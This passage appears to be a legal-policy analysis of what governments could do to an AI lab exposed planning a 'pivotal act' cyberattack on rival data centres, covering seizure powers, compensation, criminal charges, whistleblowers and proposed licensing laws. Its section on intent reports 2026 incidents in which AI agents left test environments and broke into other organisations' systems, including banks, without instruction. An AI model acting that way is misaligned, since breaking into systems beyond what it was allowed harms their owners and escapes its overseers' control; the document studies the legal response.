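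Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that a president's power to issue such an order must come from Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorised what Truman had done, and Congress had considered and rejected a similar seizure power in 1947 while writing a law on labour disputes. Truman's role as commander in chief did not let him seize private property at home to keep production going. His duty to carry out the laws did not authorise the order either, because he was in effect making a new law.

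Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson argued that the president has the most power when Congress has authorised his action and the least when he acts against Congress's wishes. When Congress has been silent, the extent of the president's power is uncertain and may depend on the circumstances.

The history of the DPA weakens a president's case for seizing a lab. In 1952 the act still contained its requisition power, but Truman did not use it. The government called the available statutory procedures too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let the power lapse in 1953. A lab's lawyers would argue that the president was claiming a power Congress had deliberately taken back. The government could reply that letting a temporary power expire isn't the same as forbidding its use, and that nobody in 1953 was thinking about software. The lab probably has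 the better argument, at least while the danger is domestic and Congress has time to act.

Congress could solve the problem by passing a law that names the circumstances in which the president could take custody of a model. This would put him in the strongest position under Jackson's framework, but the government would still have to pay for what it took. The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, which the magazine interprets as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate plan.

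An unlawful seizure might also succeed in practice. Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills on 8 April 1952. A district judge blocked it on 29 April, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the next day, and the government held the mills for nearly eight weeks until the Supreme Court ruled against it in Youngstown on 2 June. In that time, officials holding a lab could copy the weights, interview the engineers and learn how the attack was meant to work. A court could then order them to return the building and delete their copies, but they would still know what they had found out, so Youngstown would protect the shareholders' ownership much better than the lab's secrets.

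### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". A court would first ask whether the lab had lost property. Shares, buildings and chips clearly count as property, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can, so secret model weights probably count as well.

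The court would ask whether the government had taken the property or only regulated it. Seizing a data centre or the only copy of the weights would almost certainly be a taking. Operating the lab temporarily would probably be one too. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had to compensate a company whose mine it had run during the Second World War. A rule that barred the lab from releasing a model would be harder to challenge as a taking. Courts would usually weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the nature of the government's action.

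The public-use requirement would rarely be an obstacle, because courts interpret it broadly and national security would satisfy it. Compensation is normally the property's fair market value when the government takes it. Because compensation is based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, the government would not owe extra if the model turned out to be very valuable to the military. The government can also take the property first and let the owner sue for payment later.

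Taking over a leading lab could be extremely expensive. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that Trump wanted $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal year 2027. If a court valued a lab at $1.4 trillion, the government would have to pay nearly as much as that request to take it over. Compensation also includes interest, so at 4% a year, each year of delay on a $1 trillion award would add about $40 billion. A court wouldn't necessarily award the valuation from a funding round, because investors often buy shares with special rights and the whole company might sell for less.

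Exposure would probably reduce the price as well, because customers might leave and buyers would worry about prosecutions and lawsuits. The lab would argue that the government's own threats caused much of the fall, and courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the taking itself. Shareholders can still do badly in this kind of dispute, as AIG's did after the government acquired nearly 80% of the insurer in 2008 in return for a rescue loan. A trial judge ruled in 2015 that the acquisition was unlawful but awarded the shareholders nothing, because without the loan their shares would have been worthless. An appeals court later threw out the claim on other grounds.

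If a government copied the weights and left the company with its own copy, its staff and its customers, the owners could still claim compensation for the lost secrecy, but probably far less than the price of the company. The government may owe nothing for property that it lawfully seizes as evidence, or that a court orders forfeited because of a crime. This gives officials a strong financial reason to treat the attack model as evidence, even if they really want it for its capabilities.

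### The foreign and domestic plans compared

The two attack plans call for different powers, as the table shows.

| Power | Foreign-target plan | Domestic-target plan |
|---|---|---|
| DPA | Could get the military priority access to the capability; could perhaps stop the lab using a cluster for the attack | Could perhaps stop the lab using a cluster, to protect critical infrastructure |
| IEEPA | Arguable if the president cites expected foreign retaliation as the threat | Very weak without a real foreign source |
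| Export controls | Restrict foreign staff and the sending of attack tools abroad | Restrict foreign staff, but not Americans working inside the country |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Removes the lab from defence systems; doesn't stop the attack | The same |
| Plant seizure | Possible if war is imminent, or if the lab refuses a qualifying military order | Probably unavailable unless the lab refuses a qualifying military order |
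| Communications powers | Stronger if retaliation amounts to a threat of war | Very weak for data centres without a threat of war |
| Invention secrecy | Little use without a patent application | The same |

If the lab's target is foreign, the president could plausibly act under IEEPA. The target data centres are property in which foreigners have an interest, so an order forbidding the lab to interfere with them fits the wording of the law quite well. Declaring the emergency would be harder, because IEEPA requires a threat that comes largely from abroad and the lab would be the source of the initial danger. The president would have to argue that the emergency was the retaliation the attack might provoke. Courts tend to defer on such matters, and an actual warning from Beijing would make the argument much easier. Sending the attack software abroad could also violate export rules, because Commerce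 has required licences since 2022 for some software that controls intrusion tools.

None of these powers fits a purely domestic plot well. Suppose an American lab with American leaders prepares to disable American competitors' computers from a data centre in Texas. IEEPA requires a foreign threat, and there is none. Export controls don't apply if only Americans handle the model, and the plant-seizure laws don't apply because the lab hasn't refused a military order. A supply-chain-risk designation would lose the lab contracts but leave the attack model running. That leaves the DPA, but officials would be using a law about production and supply to stop a crime.

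The Insurrection Act lets the president use troops against a conspiracy that obstructs federal law, and he might claim that a plan for massive sabotage qualifies. Soldiers could surround a data centre within hours. But the act doesn't authorise the government to take ownership of the company or operate its models, and it is poorly suited to a plan that agents could stop with a search warrant. Ordinary criminal procedure would probably be the quickest lawful way to secure the machines.

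The government therefore has the powers to interrupt the attack but lacks general powers to run the lab afterwards. Officials can seize servers as evidence under a warrant, and a court can order people to stop, but neither gives officials a general right to choose a new chief executive or use the model for their own purposes. They could get both through a settlement, which a lab facing prosecution would be under great pressure to accept.

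The DPA's power to demand information is probably the most useful of these in the case of the contingency memo, because it would let officials find out whether the memo was idle talk or part of a project.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers much broader emergency powers. They can make regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or if war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. Threats to human welfare include disruption of communications, energy or health services. The threat can be entirely domestic, so the act could cover a plot against data centres if it threatened serious enough damage to essential services.

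The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including allowing the government to requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. Ministers must show that the measures are urgent, proportionate and necessary because existing law may be inadequate. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of seeing them, or they lapse. Even then they expire after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. The government didn't use these powers during the Covid-19 pandemic, which suggests that it would hesitate to use them in response to a memo. But the regulations could take effect within hours, so in a real emergency a British lab would have less legal protection than an American one.

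The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is a more routine tool but a narrower one, because it applies only to acquisitions of control over a company or asset, including intellectual property. Ministers can block such a deal, reverse it or attach conditions. The first review takes up to 30 working days, and a full assessment can take 30 more, with a possible 45-day extension. Ministers can issue interim orders while they investigate. Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, too long ago for the act to cover, so discovering a plot there would not by itself allow ministers to undo the purchase. They could intervene if the lab then sold its weights or a large stake to someone else.

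The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission unusually direct power over models. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and a provider that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

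The European Commission's power under the AI Act to withdraw a model from the market is much better suited to a dangerous product than to a secret plan. The Commission would usually gather information and evaluate the model first, which could take weeks or months. Withdrawal also doesn't stop a developer from using the model internally, and the act largely exempts research on models not yet on the market. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so if a French lab prepared an attack, French police and intelligence agencies would have to stop it. The Commission could at most keep the lab's released models off the European market.

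### China and the treatment of Ant Group

China can control a company without first finding an emergency law that applies. The Cairo Review lists cybersecurity reviews, model registration, access to computing power and informal instructions through party channels among Beijing's existing tools. It argues that Beijing has less need for formal seizure because it has so many other options.

Ant Group, the financial technology company founded by Jack Ma, shows how this can work. On 24 October 2020 Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators and banks. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's roughly $35 billion share sale, two days before trading was due to begin. Regulators then made Ant restructure its lending business and apply to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 the company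 announced that Ma would give up control, reducing his voting rights from more than 50% to about 6%. Six months later regulators fined Ant about $1 billion.

The state never took ownership of Ant, although a company owned by the city of Hangzhou got a stake in its consumer-lending business. Investors had valued Ant at more than $300 billion before the suspended share sale, and in 2023 its offer to buy back shares valued it at about $79 billion. No one was compensated for the fall, some of which may have come from market conditions. The authorities took the first decisive step in ten days, and in a little over two years they had a compliant company that its founder no longer controlled.

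Ma had only given a speech, though Ant's lending also raised real concerns about financial risk. A Chinese lab exposed planning sabotage would probably face arrests and a much faster change of leadership. Beijing would still have some reason not to nationalise the lab, because labs depend heavily on a small number of researchers. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised lab could lose its best people and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Removing the leaders while keeping the lab nominally private would fit both the Ant case and that concern.

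## Criminal liability of staff and company

Under US law, lab staff often commit a crime as soon as they agree on an attack and start preparing it. Arguing that somebody should carry out such an attack is usually legal. After exposure, prosecutors would have to work out whether the staff had been preparing an attack together or only arguing for one.

### When talk becomes a crime

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had hinted at revenge against the government in a speech. It held that a state can punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. An essay arguing that the first lab to build AGI should burn everyone else's GPUs clearly doesn't meet that standard for punishment, since it concerns a system that nobody has yet. The same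 protection would cover a researcher who defended the idea in the company chat.

The First Amendment doesn't protect an agreement to commit a particular crime, even though people make agreements by talking. The general federal conspiracy statute, 18 U.S.C. § 371 (*Conspiracy to commit offense or to defraud United States*), applies when two or more people agree to commit a federal offence and at least one of them does something to carry it out. This "overt act" can be small and otherwise legal, such as renting a server. The agreement can be informal, and a jury can infer it from how people behaved. But each defendant must have known the aim and intended to help achieve it.

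A person acting alone can also commit an attempt. Prosecutors must prove that the person intended the crime and took a "substantial step" towards it. Most federal courts borrow their test from the Model Penal Code, a model statute drafted by legal scholars, under which the step must strongly confirm the criminal purpose. The Code's examples include scouting the target and possessing materials specially designed for the crime. Mapping a competitor's network would probably qualify, as would training a model to break the particular software that runs its cluster. Buying more GPUs would not, because frontier labs do that anyway. The same purchase could still be an overt act in a conspiracy if the buyers had already agreed on the attack.

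This difference could matter at a lab where AI does most of the work. A conspiracy requires at least two persons, and no US court treats an AI system as a person. A chief executive who planned the action with the company's model and told no one else could be guilty of attempt, but not of conspiracy.

### The likely charges

The charges below are the most plausible for a plan to disable computers. A plan to blow up a data centre would also fall under arson and explosives laws.

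| Charge | Maximum prison term | Hardest element to prove |
|---|---|---|
| General conspiracy (18 U.S.C. 371) | 5 years | That people agreed to commit a specific crime and weren't just discussing it |
| Computer fraud, including attempt and conspiracy (1030) | 10 years for serious intentional damage by a first offender; 20 years or life if people are badly hurt or killed | That the defendants meant to cause damage without permission |
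| Conspiracy to damage property abroad (956(b)) | 25 years | That the law covers this kind of property |
| Expedition against a friendly nation (960) | 3 years | That a cyberattack is a military or naval expedition or enterprise |
| Seditious conspiracy (2384) | 20 years | That the plan involved force against the government |

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), codified as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, fits best. It punishes anyone who knowingly transmits a program or command and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so deleting a competitor's weights or taking its cluster offline for a week would count. For the ten-year maximum, prosecutors must also show a serious consequence, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year or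 damage to at least ten computers. Any attack on a data centre would easily exceed both thresholds. For an attempt, the court considers what the attack would have done if it had succeeded.

The CFAA has its own attempt and conspiracy clause, which doesn't mention an overt act. In *Whitfield v. United States* (2005), a money-laundering case, the Supreme Court refused to require an overt act where Congress had left that requirement out, so prosecutors could argue that the agreement alone is enough under the CFAA. They would almost certainly still look for an act, because juries are reluctant to convict people for talk alone. Defence lawyers could also argue about sentencing, since the act's detailed penalty clauses mention attempts but not conspiracies.

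### How the charges fit the three plans

**The foreign-target plan.** The CFAA covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications. A commercial Chinese data centre with American customers would probably qualify, but it would be harder to apply the act to a sealed military cluster.

A charge of conspiring to damage property abroad would carry a much longer sentence, but it may not apply. Section 956(b) protects specific property belonging to a foreign government at peace with the United States. It also protects railways, canals, bridges, airports, other public utilities, public conveyances and structures, and religious, educational or cultural property. Private data centres are not listed. Prosecutors could argue that a large cloud provider is a public utility, or that a state-owned company's servers belong to the state, but the defence could reasonably dispute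 both arguments. Prosecutors would have an easier case if the lab had chosen a university's computing cluster, or planned to shut down a data centre by cutting off the local power supply.

Section 960 forbids anyone in the United States to prepare a military or naval expedition or enterprise against a country with which it is at peace. Congress wrote it with armed men and ships in mind. Britain imprisoned Leander Starr Jameson under a similar law in 1896 for his armed raid on the Transvaal. Applying the American law to software would be new. Its maximum sentence is three years, so prosecutors would have little reason to try it when they could charge computer fraud instead.

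Computer fraud and conspiracy charges cover the plan to attack domestic targets, without difficulties over geography or foreign relations. The victims could testify that they never gave permission, and if the attack went ahead, they could sue for damages under the CFAA.

Seditious conspiracy would get more press coverage than it deserved. The U.S. Code section *Seditious conspiracy* covers plans to use force to overthrow the government, obstruct the execution of federal law or seize government property. In *Baldwin v. Franks* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the force must be directed at the government and not just at private people, so wrecking a competitor's computers wouldn't qualify. The charge would become realistic if the lab also planned to fight off federal agents, or perhaps to disable government systems so that nobody could stop it, though courts haven't settled whether a cyberattack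 is "force".

The lab's leaders could be convicted of conspiracy even though the plan in their contingency memo depended on a rival being about to deploy dangerous AI. They would argue that, because of this condition, they had agreed on nothing. But in *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a carjacker who would have killed the driver only if the driver resisted still had the intent to kill that the carjacking law required. Some federal appeals courts have also upheld conspiracy convictions when the agreement depended on a condition, particularly if the defendants expected that condition to be met.

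The leaders' better argument is that they had only written down an option and left the decision for later. If nobody had built anything, prosecutors would also have trouble finding an overt act, and they would probably investigate without bringing charges. But if the company later trained a model that was unusually good at breaking into data centres, prosecutors would use the memo against the people who wrote it, as evidence of why the model was trained.

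### If the state adopts the plan

The CFAA does not prohibit lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by American law-enforcement or intelligence agencies. With such authorisation, the NSA could run the lab's software against the same Chinese data centre without breaking the act, but the lab's engineers would commit a felony if they did it themselves.

This exemption covers only an agency's own, lawfully authorised operations, so a friendly official's private encouragement wouldn't be enough. It wouldn't excuse what the lab had done before the agency took over, though the Justice Department could decline to prosecute and the president could issue pardons. The exemption doesn't mention the armed forces, which rely on separate legal authority for their cyber operations. It would be very hard to use for the domestic-target plan, because no agency has general authority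 to destroy the computers of law-abiding American companies. Co-option is therefore a realistic way to avoid prosecution mainly for people who had planned to attack a foreign target.

### Why intent was the obstacle in 2026

Lawyers had a practical reason to discuss criminal liability in 2026, after AI agents at several labs broke into other organisations' systems without being told to. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote in July that a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to get into another organisation's systems would be committing a crime, but that the question was more complex when an autonomous agent did it. On 3 August the security expert Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI and how the case differed from the Morris worm.

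In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed many computers. He said he had meant no harm, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law then required only intent to access the computers without authorisation, not intent to damage them. Morris had deliberately released a program designed to get into other people's machines, whereas by all public accounts OpenAI's staff did not mean their agents to leave the test environment.

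By the autumn, most of the former prosecutors who spoke publicly thought this difference was decisive. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not rely on the CFAA in its current form. The department's rules require prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Kiran Raj, another former Justice Department official, who called it "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies had intended the break-ins. He also expected prosecutors to struggle to attribute an agent's intention to the company that built it. FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models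 in order to commit a crime.

Others thought prosecutors had more room to bring charges. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the published reports would read like an indictment containing a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argued that after several incidents a lab can no longer claim not to know what its agents can do. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has laws it could use against reckless testing and might decide to make an example of a company.

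Kajunju is probably right about what the labs know, but knowing that an agent might break into something is different from intending it to. Prosecutors would still have to prove an intentional break-in under the CFAA's recklessness clause, which covers someone who recklessly causes damage after intentionally accessing a computer without permission. Ohm's comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it assumes a person who intended the break-in, and that intention was missing here.

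Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed to change this. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, their AI Agent Accountability Act would apply the CFAA to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to take reasonable precautions. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies could face prison. The bill would matter most for accidents, but it could also apply to executives who planned a limited attack and lost control of the agents carrying it out.

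### What a written plan would change

A written plan for a pivotal act would make intent much easier to prove. If it named the targets and explained why the lab couldn't ask for permission, the people who approved it could hardly claim they didn't know the access was unauthorised. The lab's AI agents would be a tool, like Morris's worm, so nobody would have to decide what the agents themselves intended. The case would also meet Patel's narrow test, because the lab would have trained its model for the purpose of committing a crime.

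Courts have had less trouble with agents that a company deploys on purpose. In March 2026, a federal district court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to shop on Amazon for customers, in a dispute under the CFAA (Wu 2026). That was a civil case about shopping, so it gives little guidance on prison sentences, but Perplexity couldn't argue that its agent had accessed Amazon by accident.

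Prosecutors would still have to prove who had read the plan and agreed to it, because a draft that one researcher wrote and nobody answered isn't a conspiracy. They would also have to answer the argument that the attack was necessary to save humanity. Defendants who claim necessity generally have to show that the harm was imminent and that they had no legal alternative, and judges tend to count calling the authorities as an alternative. A lab could reply that the authorities had refused to listen for years. In 2001 the Supreme Court described it as an open question whether federal courts can recognise a necessity defence when Congress hasn't provided one, so defendants could not count on a jury hearing the argument.

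Sincerely believing that the plan was legal would not help much if the law only requires people to act "knowingly." Just Security explains that in most ordinary criminal statutes, this word means prosecutors must prove that defendants knew the facts, not that they knew the law. Laws that require people to act "willfully," however, can demand proof that defendants knew they were breaking the law.

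### Arizona's criminal investigation

Arizona opened the first publicly announced criminal investigation arising from these incidents, or at least the first to attract wide attention. On 18 November 2026 its attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office was investigating OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", as David Thomas of Reuters reported. She would not name the other companies or the banks. Her office was looking at whether there were ongoing violations of state law. The announcement came two days after California brought its civil suit against OpenAI.

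Very little is known about the case. Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) notes that Mayes had not explained what the agents did inside the banks or whether they affected any customers. It also distinguishes the investigation from the civil suit Mayes filed in October over ChatGPT's design and its appeal to minors. No charges appear to have followed by the end of November, and a criminal investigation can end without any.

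The case still matters for a lab exposed planning a pivotal act, because state prosecutors don't answer to the president and he can't pardon state crimes. If the federal government decided to protect a useful lab, a state where the victims had data centres could still charge the lab's staff. Some state offences are also easier to prove than those in the CFAA. Arizona's computer-tampering statute, for example, covers some reckless disruption of computer systems. The federal government could try to block a state prosecution by claiming that the lab had acted under federal authority, but that would be difficult if the lab had kept its plan secret from the government too.

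### Leaders, engineers and people who only knew

The leaders who approved the plan would face the greatest legal risk, because their approval is the best evidence of an agreement. An engineer who trained the attack model would face nearly as much risk if prosecutors could show that she knew what it was for. If the company had told her the work was a defensive security test, she would have a good defence unless she had deliberately avoided learning the truth.

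Knowing about a conspiracy doesn't make someone a member of it. Americans generally have no duty to report a crime, and the federal offence of concealing a felony requires some active step to hide it. So a policy researcher who read the plan, disliked it and went back to work would probably not be guilty of anything. If he deleted the file after hearing that investigators were interested, he could face up to 20 years in prison for destroying evidence, four times the maximum for general conspiracy. Lying to an FBI agent is a separate crime with a maximum of five years in most cases. Prosecutors often charge this kind of cover-up because it is easier to prove than the original plan.

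An employee who resigns may still be criminally liable. If she has joined a conspiracy, she must do something to withdraw from it, such as telling the others that she is out or going to the authorities, and in *Smith v. United States* (2013) the Supreme Court put the burden of proving withdrawal on the defendant. If she withdraws after the first overt act, she remains liable for the conspiracy itself, though withdrawing can protect her from liability for what the others do later.

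An executive who proposed the attack and was refused would not be guilty of conspiracy, which requires an agreement. The same chapter of the U.S. Code makes it an offence to solicit a crime of violence, but that crime must involve physical force against people or property, and a plan to switch off computers remotely might not.

### The company

Prosecutors could charge the lab as well as its staff. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company has been criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, if they act at least partly for its benefit. This can apply even when the employees break company rules. Disabling every competitor would help the business, which could satisfy the benefit requirement even if a small team said it had acted for humanity and not for the shareholders.

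The ordinary maximum fine for a company that commits a felony is $500,000, which is trivial for a frontier lab. However, a court can instead fine the company up to twice the loss the crime caused, which could be enormous if data centres were destroyed. A convicted lab could also lose its government contracts.

Officials who wanted the model might value forfeiture more than any fine. Under the CFAA, a court must order anyone it convicts to forfeit their interest in personal property used in the crime or intended for it. The servers and probably the attack model's weights would qualify. If only the engineers were convicted, the company could argue that they had never owned the weights, which gives prosecutors a strong reason to charge the company too. Under the act, no property right exists in such items, so the government might also try to take them through a separate civil case.

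A trial could destroy the company before anyone had decided what to do with its technology. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002 for obstructing an investigation, and the Supreme Court's reversal in 2005 came too late to save it. Since then prosecutors have often postponed or dropped charges against large companies in return for a fine, an outside monitor and changes in management. They might well offer an exposed lab similar terms.

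### Cooperating witnesses and whistleblowers

The first member of a conspiracy to help the prosecution usually gets the best deal, so staff who trusted one another before the exposure might soon stop doing so. Prosecutors can offer immunity or ask the judge for a much shorter sentence, and a junior engineer facing ten years would have a strong reason to explain what the chief executive's vague messages meant. The Justice Department also treats companies more leniently if they identify the people involved, so the lab's own lawyers might give prosecutors the staff's chat logs.

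People who report the plan but took no part in it need protection from their employer more than from prosecutors. No general US law lets private-sector employees sue if they are punished for reporting a federal crime. It is a crime to retaliate against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence, but the employee depends on prosecutors to enforce that law. Federal law also protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, but that protection does not cover giving the same documents to a journalist.

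California offers more protection, which matters because many of the labs are there. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would help a safety researcher more than an accountant who had noticed strange spending. Another California law protects almost any employee who tells the authorities about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. It more clearly covers an employee who reports a plan to break into competitors' computers than one who reports a contingency memo, which a careful lawyer might not consider illegal.

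Employees might still not use these protections. California alleges in its suit against OpenAI that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. Employees who had worked on the plan would have a stronger reason to stay quiet, because whistleblower laws protect their jobs but don't give them immunity from prosecution. They would need to negotiate immunity with prosecutors before handing anything over.

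## Licensing, security clearances and standing oversight

Prosecuting the lab would still leave its competitors with similar models. Congress would probably also ask why nobody in government had known what the lab was building. Lawmakers could require labs to get a license before training or using powerful models, require security clearances for lab staff, or place outside monitors inside the companies. American law required very little of this in December 2026, so lawmakers would have to create most of a permanent system from scratch.

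### How aviation, drug and nuclear licences work

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests three American regulators as models for AI licensing, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer then needs a production certificate to build copies, and each aircraft needs its own certificate before it can fly. The FAA can't check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do checks on its behalf. This works badly if the company hides something. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, after employees concealed how flight-control software on the 737 MAX worked.

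The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees a drug before it is a finished product. A company must apply to the FDA before testing a new drug on people, then wait 30 days, during which the FDA can put the trial on hold. After the trials, the company needs a separate approval to sell the drug. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires permission both to build a reactor and to run it, and licenses the individual operators at the controls.

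Nuclear licensing is the best fit for a pivotal act, because a lab planning one would never sell the model it meant to use in the attack. A licence required only for releases would not cover that model. A reactor needs an operating licence even if its owner uses all the electricity, and an AI law could likewise require a licence for internal use of a model.

Under such a law, a lab would apply before a large training run and describe the model's purpose, the planned safety tests and how it would secure the weights. It would need further approval before its own staff could use the finished model. Officials would need a rule for later changes, since a lab could get approval for an ordinary coding model and then fine-tune it to break into data centres. The lab could still lie on its application, as Boeing's case shows. But prosecutors would find it much easier to prove that a lab trained a model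 without a licence than that its leaders conspired to attack someone.

Exposure alone might not be enough to get such a law passed. Mark and Scher point out that the United States created the FAA in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon that killed 128 people. Even then, Congress took about two years to act. Lawmakers would face less pressure over a plan that government agents stopped before anyone was hurt.

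### What the law required in December 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing. Developers can submit very capable models to the government for up to 30 days before release, and the benchmarks may stay classified (Forrest 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*). The NSA decides which models qualify (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*) and designs the tests with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had lost a third of its staff under Trump.

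Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, which Trump rejected because he feared it would stifle innovation. If officials and the developer disagree after the 30 days, the developer can apparently release the model anyway. A lab preparing an attack would have no duty to submit its model and a strong incentive to withhold it.

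A few days later the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on AI in the national-security agencies. Forrest dates it to 5 June and Klare to 6 June. It bans using AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans and lets the government end contracts with suppliers that have repeatedly acted against its policy. A single exposed plan might not count as repeated conduct, though federal agencies can usually end contracts for their own convenience.

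The states require more. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to produce incident reports and risk assessments that might reveal a plan for unilateral action. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Of the California, New York and Illinois laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). None of these laws requires a lab to get a state's permission to train a model.

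### Bills in Congress

Like Senator Blackburn's draft, one pending federal bill mentions nationalisation without authorising it. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. The department would have to develop options, including nationalisation, for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. It would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements. Congress would have to pass another law before the government could take over a lab.

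In the meantime, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require anyone who starts a training run above 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of a frontier model, to join the programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy the model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill defines "deploy" as giving outsiders access, so it doesn't forbid internal use. The department might find the attack capability by testing the weights if it knew which model to ask for. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the bill as a foundation for more effective governance.

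The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is better suited to stopping a secret project. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. The lab could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

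The bill's definition of catastrophic risk fits AI accidents better than deliberate plots. It requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. One clause covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight", which might exclude an attack that the lab's staff supervised. Another clause covers a model that helps develop a cyber weapon, and prosecutors or officials could rely on that one. Both the foreign-target and domestic-target plans could qualify if the expected damage was large enough. The contingency memo would not qualify, because nothing would be imminent.

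The FRONTIER Act also exempts lawful activity by the federal government, so an agency that took over the foreign-target plan could perhaps continue it. Trahan's office says this procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who wanted to freeze an exposed lab under another law would need different grounds, such as a criminal investigation.

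The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and approval for each model before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A new department could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet or disable them.

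The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The bill would forbid companies to train, modify or fine-tune such systems until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. That pause would apply to the lab and to every competitor it had wanted to stop. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face 20 years in prison, and others a ten-year ban from the industry.

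Most of the proposals from the following two months were plans for the next Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Representative Ro Khanna's plan to introduce a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Representative Ted Lieu planned to push a bill that would make companies keep a technical means of shutting down their systems. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that negotiators in the Senate had been working since at least September on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

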